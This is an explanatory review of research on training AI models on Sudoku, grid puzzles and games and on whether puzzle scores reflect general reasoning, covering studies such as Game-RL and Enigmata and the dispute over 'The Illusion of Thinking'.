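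The basic experiment takes a model trained on puzzles and a copy without that training, and compares them on tasks that were not part of the puzzle training. This cancels out some flaws in the tests. For example, if a few of the answers were in the model's original training data, both copies were trained on them. A good experiment also includes a third copy with the same amount of training on other data, such as maths questions, to check whether a gain comes from the puzzles or from extra training of any kind.

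Improvement on a new task is also stronger evidence of general reasoning when the task differs more from the training puzzles. A model trained on 4×4 Sudokus might learn to solve larger ones, which would be weak evidence, or puzzles with other rules. It might also get better at reading charts or planning deliveries, and better delivery plans would be strong evidence.

### Fine-tuning Llama on grid puzzles

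Ren and colleagues, whose VGRP-Bench showed how badly the models of early 2025 did on pictured puzzles, also fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision on such puzzles in two ways. In one, the model learned to output the finished grid from a picture of the puzzle. In the other, it learned to write out the steps of a conventional solver. They generated 100,000 examples of each type of puzzle for training and validation.

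The untrained model solved no puzzles. Training it on solutions or on solver steps greatly improved how well it read and solved easy puzzles of the types it had trained on, but it still struggled at the medium and hard levels. Neither method was better overall. Solutions worked better for Field-Explore, and solver steps worked better for Aquarium. Ren and colleagues suspect that the steps give the model more to learn from but also more chances to go wrong. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time completes the whole sequence without an error only 61% of the time.

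They then tested the trained models on each other's puzzles, using four types with increasingly different rules: Sudoku, Odd-Even Sudoku (which also marks cells as odd or even), Renzoku (which marks neighbouring cells with consecutive digits) and Aquarium. The solve rate stayed high between Sudoku and Odd-Even Sudoku, but a model trained on Sudoku solved no Aquarium puzzles. The pattern was similar for both training methods. Eliminating candidates is as useful in Aquarium as in Sudoku, so the model trained on the solver's steps had apparently learned how they apply to Sudoku rather than a method it could use elsewhere.

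Even the success on Odd-Even Sudoku may not show much. Ren and colleagues say that no two puzzles in their data share a solution, but easy Sudokus are 4×4 and only 288 such grids exist, so the training data must have contained either very few easy Sudokus or many repeated solutions. A model could memorise most of the 288 grids and pick one that matches the givens. This would also work for 4×4 Odd-Even Sudokus, but not for Aquarium.

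### How a verifiable reward works

Fine-tuning of this kind teaches a model to reproduce prepared text. Most later studies instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training reinforces the good ones. Puzzles are a convenient source of training data for this because a program can check each answer and calculate a score, called a verifiable reward.

Take the 4×4 Sudoku from the first section, with its fifth given, and ask which digit belongs in r1c2. The answer is 2. The model writes 12 responses, and the checker gives 1 point to each that ends in 2 and 0 to the others. Suppose three are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A common method called GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

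- each right response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- each wrong response gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Training then makes the three right responses slightly more likely and the nine wrong ones slightly less likely. If all 12 are right, or all are wrong, the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The checker tests only the answer, not the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets as much credit as a sound deduction. A model that guessed among four digits would get three out of 12 right on average, the same score as in this example. Asking for the whole grid or offering more options makes lucky guesses rarer.

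The programs that check puzzle answers can also contain errors. *AutoLogi* (2025), which has language models write the checking programs for its logic puzzles, found errors in about 3% of the results. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes faults in Enigmata, a widely used puzzle collection. For Light Up, a puzzle about placing lamps, the checker accepted only one stored solution even when others were valid. This fault lowers a model's score when the puzzle is used as a test, and during training it also teaches the model to avoid correct answers.

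### Training vision-language models on games

*Game-RL* (Tong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more complete versions of the experiment. The team, led from Fudan University, turned 30 games into questions about pictures. They used 20 games for training and held out the other ten, including Sudoku and Minesweeper, for testing. Only two of the training games, Tents and Star Battle, are clearly constraint puzzles. The others include Sokoban, Tetris and solitaire. The questions are usually about part of a game, such as which colour belongs in one cell of a 4×4 Sudoku that uses colours instead of digits.

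They trained three models on 5,000 questions each, with a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer. The outside benchmarks cover maths problems with diagrams, charts from scientific papers, college-level exam questions and general picture questions. These are the average scores before and after training, in percent:

| Model | 20 trained games | 10 held-out games | 7 outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
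| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.8 → 32.1 | 27.1 → 30.5 | 50.0 → 52.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 22.2 → 29.4 | 20.1 → 23.9 | 45.8 → 48.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.5 → 33.1 | 27.6 → 28.8 | 54.2 → 56.1 |

The gains on tasks other than puzzles are small but consistent. Every model improved on all seven benchmarks. Each score is an average of five test runs, which doesn't show how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

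On the held-out games, the clearest gains were in the category that includes Sudoku, where all three models improved by 5 to 6 points. InternVL3 got slightly worse in two of the other three categories. So some of the improvement transferred to new types of puzzle, unlike in Ren and colleagues' experiment. The variety of games may have helped. When Tong and colleagues trained a smaller model on about 5,000 questions, it scored higher on outside tests if the questions came from 20 games rather than four.

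Qwen was also tested on six games in which it had to make moves and see the results. After training, its average completion rate rose from 12% to 24%. The rate rose from 12% to 24% on Sudoku and from 26% to 62% on the Tower of Hanoi, which was not among the training games, but stayed at zero on the eight queens puzzle. These results come from an easier version of the test, because under the original conditions the model scored zero both before and after training.

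#### The comparison with maths training

Tong and colleagues also gave copies of Qwen the same kind of reinforcement learning on three sets of maths questions:

| Training data | Held-out games | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 geometry and function questions (MAVIS) | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| 8,000 mainly geometry questions (Multimodal-Open-R1) | +1.2 | +1.9 |
| 8,000 maths questions (MultiMath) | +1.3 | +2.9 |
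| 5,000 game questions | +2.8 | +2.4 |
| Game questions and MultiMath together | +3.8 | +3.3 |

Tong and colleagues stress that training on games worked about as well on the outside benchmarks as training on maths questions, with less data and even though several of those benchmarks test maths. This is a fair argument for using games as training material, but it also means that much of the gain may not come from anything specific to games.

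The last row supports this suspicion. If game and maths questions taught different skills, training on both should have raised the score on the outside benchmarks by up to 5.3 points, the sum of the separate gains. It rose by 3.3, only 0.4 more than with MultiMath alone. On the held-out games, by contrast, the combined gain was 3.8, close to the 4.1 obtained by adding the separate gains. The game questions seem to have taught something specific about games, but their effect on the outside benchmarks mostly overlapped with that of maths training.

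In a longer training run of 20,000 questions, Qwen similarly kept improving on the trained games but gained little more on outside benchmarks. Over the first 5,000 questions, its score averaged 1.9 points above its starting level on the games and 2.3 points above it on the benchmarks. Over the last 5,000, it was 12.9 points above on the games and 3.0 on the benchmarks.

In another experiment, Tong and colleagues varied the difficulty of the training questions. Training on easy questions alone raised the average score on outside tasks to 52.4%, hard questions alone raised it to 52.1%, and a mixture of all levels raised it to 52.7%. These results give little support to their conclusion that the complex reasoning in the harder questions is crucial for transfer.

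#### When more skill at games comes with lower scores elsewhere

The strongest evidence that a model can get better at puzzles without getting better at general reasoning comes from the same paper. Tong and colleagues also fine-tuned the three models on written solutions to the game questions. Scores on the trained games rose by 23 to 25 points, more than three times as much as with reinforcement learning, but all three models' scores on the outside benchmarks fell, by between 0.8 and 4.8 points.

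They attribute the lower scores on outside tasks to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while learning a narrow new task. Games aren't the only cause, because fine-tuning on written geometry solutions also lowered these scores. The comparison between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning isn't entirely clean either, since fine-tuning used 40,000 examples and reinforcement learning used 5,000. But an evaluator who looked only at the trained games would have judged the fine-tuned models to be the better reasoners.

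#### Other visual training sets

In *SPHINX*, Alam, Chae and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen models on 32,000 generated picture questions of 20 types and held out five other types for testing. They report gains on the trained types, the held-out types and several outside benchmarks. To answer the questions, a model must recognise symmetries, count shapes or compare charts. The researchers designed them so that a person could answer by looking, without pencil and paper. Improvement on such questions could reflect better perception as easily as better reasoning.

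Some of the held-out types closely resemble trained ones. For example, training included finding the odd one out among patterned strips, and the held-out test included the same task with patterned tiles. Alam and colleagues also write that they chose training questions to be as similar as possible to the test questions of the same type. If they did this literally, it would inflate the gains on the trained types but not on the outside benchmarks.

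Video models may also benefit. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a video generator trained on mazes, Sokoban and FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots with paths. It scored 60.2 on a test of other kinds of visual reasoning, compared with 26.2 for CogVideoX1.5, a generator of the same size. This gap of 34 points is far larger than the gains of two or three points on the outside benchmarks in *Game-RL*. But unless the trained model started out as CogVideoX1.5, some of the gap comes from other differences between the two models.

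*Trace* (2026) trains on a broader mixture of 64,000 questions from 11 visual domains, only two of which are puzzles and games, and tests on 24 outside benchmarks. A mixture like this may train a better model, but any improvement would be hard to attribute to the puzzles.

### From text puzzles to mathematics

Text puzzles don't test visual perception, and most studies that train models on them look for transfer to maths. *Enigmata* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced 36 types of text puzzle, each with a generator and a checker. Its test set has 1,901 puzzles, according to a breakdown in *SAT-RL* (2026), and about two fifths are constraint puzzles such as Sudoku, Star Battle and Hitori.

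Chen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the collection. They report that it beat OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini on the team's own test and on ARC-AGI, where it scored 32.8%, and that it also improved at maths. ARC Prize reports a higher score for o3-mini, 34.5%, so the comparison presumably used different tasks or settings. The trained model scored only 0.6% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

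They also added the puzzles to the training of Seed1.5-Thinking, a much larger model from ByteDance, and report further gains on competition maths and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This is evidence that puzzles can help even a strong model. It also confirms that at least one developer has trained a general model on Sudokus, so that model's Sudoku score is less informative.

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues ran a stricter test in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on constraint puzzles, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. They tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of olympiad-level problems. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. The model also got better at puzzles with larger grids than those it had trained on.

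A rise of 20 points is much larger than Tong and colleagues' two or three, but it comes from a much more lenient measure, which counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds. If all the problems were equally hard, a model that solved each one in 0.54% of attempts would solve 16% of them at least once in 32 tries, and a model that did so in 1.4% of attempts would solve 36%. The improvement on a single attempt could therefore be less than one percentage point. It could also be much larger if the model reliably solves some problems and never solves others.

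Other studies found that the benefit depends on the subject:

- *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) reports gains in most areas of maths, with nonograms helping most in geometry. Scores in applied and computational maths fell slightly after training on every type of puzzle.
- *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that puzzle training helped with maths but not with writing code.
- *When Domains Interact* (2026) looked at the opposite direction and found that training on maths or science did little for logic and puzzle tests. On the logic test, only training on logic problems brought the model to about 97%, while models trained on other subjects mostly levelled off near 30%.

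The last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that maths and puzzles draw on one general ability, because practising either should then help with the other. *When Domains Interact* suggests that models see few logic problems in their original training and need direct practice with them. If so, a model that reasons well about other things can score low on puzzles because it lacks practice.

Puzzle training didn't help with coding, the closest of these subjects to practical work. The outside benchmarks in *Game-RL* are exam-style questions about pictures, which are fairly different from the robot path planning and logistics scheduling that Ren and colleagues give as reasons to care about puzzles.

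### Other explanations for the gains

**Output format.** A model may score higher after training only because the grader can now read its answers. This matters most for small models, which often break the required format. Ren and colleagues repaired badly formatted answers before grading, so format probably explains little of Llama's improvement on the puzzles it was trained on. Tong and colleagues had a language model judge whether each answer matched the correct one, before and after training, which should also reduce the effect. Some training explicitly aims to improve formatting, as in a preliminary reinforcement learning experiment where Ren and colleagues gave part of the reward for an answer that a program could extract.

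**Answer length.** Longer reasoning can raise a score without any new training, as it did for GPT-5.2 in Pencil Puzzle Bench. Shorter reasoning can also help if the model would otherwise reach the length limit. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* gives zero to any response that reaches that limit before the reasoning ends, so a model could improve just by learning to stop in time. To rule this out, a study would have to compare the trained and untrained copies at equal length.

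Reinforcement learning could raise a model's success rate on a question from four in ten attempts to six in ten without teaching it to solve anything new. Maniparambil and colleagues' measure partly guards against mistaking this kind of gain for new ability. It gives a model full credit for a problem if it succeeds at least once in 32 attempts, so becoming more consistent on problems it could already solve would barely change its score.

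**Perception.** Training on puzzles may raise scores on other tasks by improving a model's perception rather than its reasoning. Studies of text puzzles avoid this explanation because they involve no pictures, but it is a serious possibility for *Game-RL*. Tong and colleagues compared one model's answers before and after training and concluded that both its perception and its reasoning had improved. But their percentages for the outside benchmarks correspond to only 140 answers. Perception seems to have improved in 19 of these and worsened in eight. Reasoning improved in 12 and worsened in nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

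Tong and colleagues left the image encoder unchanged during training, so any improvement in perception must have come from the language model making better use of the encoder's output. This might explain why chart reading improved by 4 points in two of the three models. Better perception of this kind would be a reason to train on games shown as images, but not evidence that the games exercise general reasoning.

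The gains might come from extra training of any kind, and the copies of Qwen trained on maths test this explanation. On the held-out games, game questions helped more than twice as much as any set of maths questions, so extra training alone can't account for that gain. It might account for most of the gain on the outside benchmarks. Training another copy on the same game questions, but with random rewards, could test this. If that copy improved nearly as much on charts and geometry, solving the games correctly would have contributed little to the gain there.

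## From a puzzle score to a claim about general reasoning

Researchers draw general conclusions from models' failures on puzzles as well as from their successes. In June 2025, a team at Apple argued that the reasoning models of the time may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Their main evidence was that the models' scores on four text puzzles fell to zero as the puzzles got bigger. Critics replied that the test itself had caused some of the failures.

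### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses four puzzles whose size can vary while the rules stay the same. The model lists a sequence of moves, rather than filling in a grid as in Sudoku, and a simulator checks each move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

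The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Most could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and the team analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy soon dropped to zero. In River Crossing, Claude failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings.

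Shojaee and colleagues also found that the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, even though they had many tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models couldn't reliably carry out a procedure, even one they had been given.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, raised several objections. The most damaging concerned River Crossing, where Shojaee and colleagues had used puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. These puzzles have no solution, but a model that correctly recognised this still scored zero.

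Lawsen also objects that some answers are too long for the models' output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle but not for the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. The limit can't explain failure at eight disks, where the full list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped on their own before reaching the limit, citing one output that said "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

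When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well, though the test included only a few trials. But that program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model may remember it. Writing the program shows that a model knows the method, but doesn't test whether it can follow the method without losing track of the steps, as listing the moves does.

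### Replies and reruns

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but kept their conclusion. They report that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically comes around move 40 of 255. Shortening the output to save space would not by itself explain an illegal move.

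Small slips could still explain much of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would solve the five-disk puzzle in 73% of attempts, the eight-disk puzzle in 8% and the ten-disk puzzle almost never. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a test of this idea that always used ten disks but varied how many of the opening moves the models had to list. The disks' labels were shuffled so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy fell as the list got longer, roughly as it would if small random errors accumulated.

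Shojaee and colleagues reject the related explanation that random sampling of the next token causes the errors. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token, and it still failed at eight disks. But the most probable token can also be wrong, so this doesn't rule out slips. Their own figures provide a better argument against a constant error rate. Near-perfect accuracy over 31 moves requires an error rate well below 1% per move, whereas a first error around move 40 suggests a rate of about 2.5%. Each move apparently gets harder with more disks to track.

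Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time so that output length couldn't be the problem, but the model still failed consistently on the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks upward. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally but without progress.

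On River Crossing, the rerun reversed the original result. When the rerun used only solvable puzzles, Gemini easily handled three pairs with a two-person boat, and even solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat. The 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings, but its solution repeats one simple pattern in which two pairs row over and one pair rows back, so every actor always stays with their own agent. Gemini had the most trouble with five pairs and a three-person boat, a puzzle with very few solutions. Size was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as it was for several of the grid puzzles in earlier sections.

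Later work on the Tower of Hanoi took the objections into account. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes tests with at most eight disks, which avoid excessive length and impossible puzzles. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) instead reports on a 20-disk task with 1,048,575 moves. Its method requests one move at a time, discards suspicious responses, and repeats the request until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes.

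Voting can make an unreliable model very reliable. Suppose the model gets each move right 99% of the time and, in the worst case, its wrong answers always agree with each other. If attempts are independent and an answer is accepted once it leads by four votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 100 million moves, so the chance of any error in a puzzle of about a million moves is about 1%. But people chose to split the puzzle into single moves and to vote on each one, so success is evidence about the whole system more than about the model's ability to plan.

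A score of zero in this dispute could mean that a model didn't know the method, lost its place, stopped early, or faced an impossible puzzle. Only the first two are failures of reasoning, and many people would call the second a failure of concentration. A high score can be just as ambiguous, since a model may have reached the answer through insight, found it by searching, or remembered it.

### What a general claim needs

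To claim that a puzzle score reflects general reasoning, an evaluator has to show that the puzzles sample reasoning fairly, that nothing else explains the scores, and that the scores predict performance on other tasks. Bean and colleagues looked for each of these types of evidence in their review. They also recommend first defining what a benchmark is meant to measure, and "reasoning" is an especially broad term. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 78.2% gave a definition, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

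Fair sampling, or content validity, requires tasks that cover all the important aspects of an ability. Constraint puzzles fall far short of this for reasoning. Sudoku mainly tests deduction, one of the five kinds of reasoning that Lymperaiou and colleagues distinguish, and requires little analogy or inference of rules from examples. It is also an unusual sample of deduction. The rules are complete, the information is reliable and the solver usually knows that exactly one answer exists, whereas someone diagnosing a fault in a machine has none of these advantages.

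How evaluators choose the puzzles matters too. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it won't predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Puzzle designers similarly choose grids that a person can finish. Waugh took the 20 most common varieties for which the solver had verified solutions, which is a sensible way to build a test but doesn't produce a representative sample of reasoning.

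Earlier sections described many other influences on the score, including misread outlines, clicks in the wrong column, timeouts and altered givens. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the side skills involved separately and checking whether puzzle failures correlate with failures in those skills. A transcription test does this for visual Sudoku.

Two tests can also agree because their answers share a format, even when they have little else in common. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on dozens of benchmarks. For a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, it estimated how much a shared concept and a shared scoring format each contributed to the agreement between two benchmarks. The coefficient for format was about twice as large (0.275 against 0.138). If two puzzle tests both require a complete grid in a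 strict format, their results may agree partly because some models are better than others at producing that format.

### Whether puzzle scores predict other scores

Evidence on whether a test's scores predict performance elsewhere is less common than evidence on the test's design. Only 35.2% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with a comparison to similar benchmarks, and 31.2% with a comparison to a more realistic setting. Figures from Epoch AI allow a rough comparison for Pencil Puzzle Bench. Epoch AI is a research organisation that combines results on many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

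These are the six models with the best results in Waugh's study. Where Waugh tested several settings of a model, the table uses the one with the highest single-shot score:

| Model | Released | ECI | Single-shot | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.55 | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.07 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.72 | 9.7% | 26.7% |
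| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.75 | 27.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.43 | 4.3% | 13.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 153.41 | 10.3% | 26.7% |

None of the other models in the study solved more than 10% of the puzzles in either mode, and models such as GPT-5 (150.00), Claude Opus 4.5 (149.62) and Kimi K2.5 (148.38) also have lower ECI values. Claude Fable 5, with an ECI of 161.00, solved almost every puzzle in what was probably the agentic set. Across the whole range, models with higher puzzle scores are also more capable in general.

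The association between puzzle scores and ECI is weak evidence that the puzzles measure general reasoning, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Any two scores that rise over time will be correlated, whether or not they depend on the same ability. A test of Latin translation would probably show the same association with ECI.

Comparing models of about the same age removes most of this effect. The six models in the table were released within about three months of each other. The rank correlation between their ECI and single-shot scores is 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With only six models, a random order would give a correlation at least this high about one time in eight. The agentic correlation is 0.5, and those scores come from different sets of puzzles. The ECI values are also too close together to rank these models reliably. The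 interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 151.2 to 160.3, which covers the values of all the others.

The comparison is weaker still because it depends on which reasoning settings are used. Epoch AI gives each model one ECI value regardless of its reasoning effort, but raising the effort alone increased GPT-5.2's score from 0.3% to 27.0%. If the table used the two Claude models' scores without extended thinking (0.3% each), the correlation would fall from 0.6 to about 0.1.

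Desai and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. Models' rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched their rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they matched those on other reasoning benchmarks. The team also tried to predict individual answers on pairs of benchmarks, using either one ability value per model or a separate value for each benchmark. Separate values helped slightly more when both benchmarks tested reasoning than when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge. Neither analysis showed a reasoning ability distinct from knowledge.

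One possible reason is that a single general factor dominates all these scores, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for it. They suggest removing that factor from each benchmark's scores and checking what still correlates. For a puzzle test, this would mean asking whether models that do better on Sudoku than their general level predicts also do better than predicted on other tasks, such as checking proofs. A positive result would be much better evidence than the association with ECI.

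### Sudoku next to everyday pictures

*Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced VisReason, a benchmark that allows a closer comparison because it includes Sudoku alongside nine other categories. Its 1,505 questions cover tasks such as finding differences between two pictures, working out where a photo was taken, and judging chess positions. Most of this material is less common in exams than the material in older picture tests. When captions replaced the images, one model's score fell by at most 6.35% on three established benchmarks but by 48% on VisReason.

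These are the scores on Sudoku and the average scores on the other nine categories:

| | Sudoku | Other nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| People | 45.6% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.2% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.0% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 15.0% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 12.5% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 8.0% | 36.0% |

GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro on Sudoku but was 14 points behind on everything else, so choosing between them by Sudoku score would have meant picking the weaker model for the other tasks. GPT-5.2 also came within eight points of people on Sudoku, yet it scored 4.7% on finding differences between pictures, where people scored 77.4%. Some of that gap is due to the requirement to draw a fairly accurate box around each difference. With more effort, GPT-5-mini got better on average at the other categories but worse at Sudoku.

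Across the 20 models that Guo and colleagues tested, using GPT-5-mini's scores at medium effort, the rank correlation between Sudoku and the average of the other categories is about 0.7. Sudoku scores correlate no more closely with scores on the deductive questions (0.64) than with those on geolocation (0.66). If Sudoku measured deduction in particular, the correlation with the deductive questions should be higher.

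This comparison is only suggestive, because most models scored too low on Sudoku for the results to be informative. Guo and colleagues' example question asks for the digit in one cell, so a random guess among nine digits would be right 11% of the time. If the other Sudoku questions are similar, 15 of the 20 models did worse than guessing. The deductive reasoning category also includes matrix and sequence puzzles, where the solver has to infer the rule.

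### VRIQ and the limits of diagnosis

*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested whether visual reasoning carries over from one kind of picture to another. Its 1,391 multiple-choice puzzles resemble those in IQ tests, with tasks such as rotating a figure or completing a sequence. Some use abstract shapes and others use real objects. Seventeen older or smaller models averaged 26.8% on the abstract puzzles, close to guessing, and 41.3% on those with real objects. Three 2026 models scored between 41.3% and 70.9% on the abstract puzzles and between 67.0% and 78.2% on those with real objects. People scored 90.3% and 97.7%, respectively.

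The newer models' scores varied widely across puzzle types. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 84.8% of the rotation puzzles with abstract figures but only 35.1% of those with real objects. Claude Opus 5 did about equally well on both, at 76.8% and 74.2%, but solved only 23.8% of the abstract puzzles about three-dimensional shapes. The abstract and real-object puzzles weren't matched one for one, so differences in difficulty may explain some of these gaps. Still, a good score on one kind of visual puzzle was a poor predictor of the score on another, even when both were supposed to test the same skill.

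To find out why models fail, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had five of them describe a puzzle before answering it. They used 209 natural-image puzzles that a text description can capture without revealing the rule. Another model, GPT-5.2, compared each description with one that people had checked. The last column below follows from the published percentages:

| Model | Right answers | Right descriptions | Right answers after a right description | Right answers after a wrong description |
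|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 26.8% | 12.0% | 52.0% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7% | 62.2% | 69.2% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.3% | 90.7% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 85.6% | 91.1% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.0% | 84.7% | 88.1% | 88% |

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues emphasise that the strongest models still failed 9% to 12% of the puzzles they had described correctly. These are probably reasoning errors. But the last column suggests that the method no longer separates perception from reasoning in the newest models. GPT-4o nearly always failed after a wrong description, though there were only 16 such cases, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did just as well after a wrong description as after a right one.

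Either the judge rejected descriptions that were good enough, or the models used details from the picture that they hadn't written down. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues allow for both explanations and warn that a failed description isn't a reliable signal. The same caution applies to Sudoku transcription tests, which also rely on what a model writes about the board.

Other tests in VRIQ show that a score depends partly on the test conditions. Giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B a correct description raised its score on sequence puzzles by 28 points. OpenAI's o3 solved 40.2% of the natural rotation puzzles without tools and 91.8% when it could run code and manipulate the image. Both scores are accurate, but they support very different claims about how well o3 reasons.

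### Why people are a poor guide to models

Much of Sudoku's appeal as a reasoning test comes from a long-established finding in psychology that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Sudoku could plausibly fit this pattern. A player who makes no notes has to keep several candidates in mind while checking rows, columns and boxes, which uses working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and manipulate at once. Many other reasoning tasks also depend on working memory, so a person with more of it may be better at all of them.

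A correlation like this describes differences between people, who have broadly similar brains and limits. It may not hold among models, whose limits are different. A model can write out every candidate in its reasoning, so limited working memory may matter less than a misread gridline or a token limit. Models also differ in how much they have practised. The small networks trained only on Sudoku can't do other things, as any person who solves very hard Sudokus can.

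On VRIQ's abstract puzzles, people averaged between 85.0% and 93.3% in every category, while Claude Opus 5's scores ranged from 23.8% to 76.8% across categories. The human averages don't show whether the same people did well in each category. Still, the results help explain why we expect someone with one of these abilities to have the others, and why that expectation can mislead us about models.

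Which test is harder can also depend on whether people or models take it. Shojaee and colleagues note that people did better on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American maths competition, than on the 2024 edition, while models did worse. They suggest that the models had seen more of the older problems in training. Few human contestants would have that advantage, so a score may be a weaker measure of a model's mathematical ability than of a person's.

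We can usually infer a broad ability in people from a narrow test because we have much other evidence about how human abilities correlate. Evaluators who want to use one of these correlations to support a claim about models have to find it again in models, preferably ones of similar age and with known training.

### What a narrow test is good for

Puzzle tests can still be useful. A well-built Sudoku test can be a valid test of Sudoku, much as GSM8K is of grade-school maths, and it can be graded exactly and use newly generated boards.

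Puzzles are especially useful for comparing conditions, such as text versus pictures or with and without a checker, because those comparisons don't depend on whether Sudoku represents reasoning as a whole. Shojaee and colleagues defend their puzzles partly on these grounds, saying they focused on how a model behaves as one puzzle grows rather than on comparing different puzzles. This use of the results is more modest than their conclusion about general barriers.

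A narrow test can also disprove a general claim. A few failures on fresh, solvable 4×4 Sudokus in plain text are enough to refute the claim that a model can reliably follow any short list of explicit rules. Success on those puzzles can't prove the claim, because it leaves every other set of rules untested.

Some practical tasks closely resemble constraint puzzles. A nurses' rota, like a Sudoku grid, must satisfy hard rules, in this case about shifts, rest days and qualifications. A model that often breaks the rules of Sudoku is a poor choice for drawing up rotas unless it can use a constraint solver. A hospital would still need to test the model on real rotas, where staff fall ill and some rules conflict.
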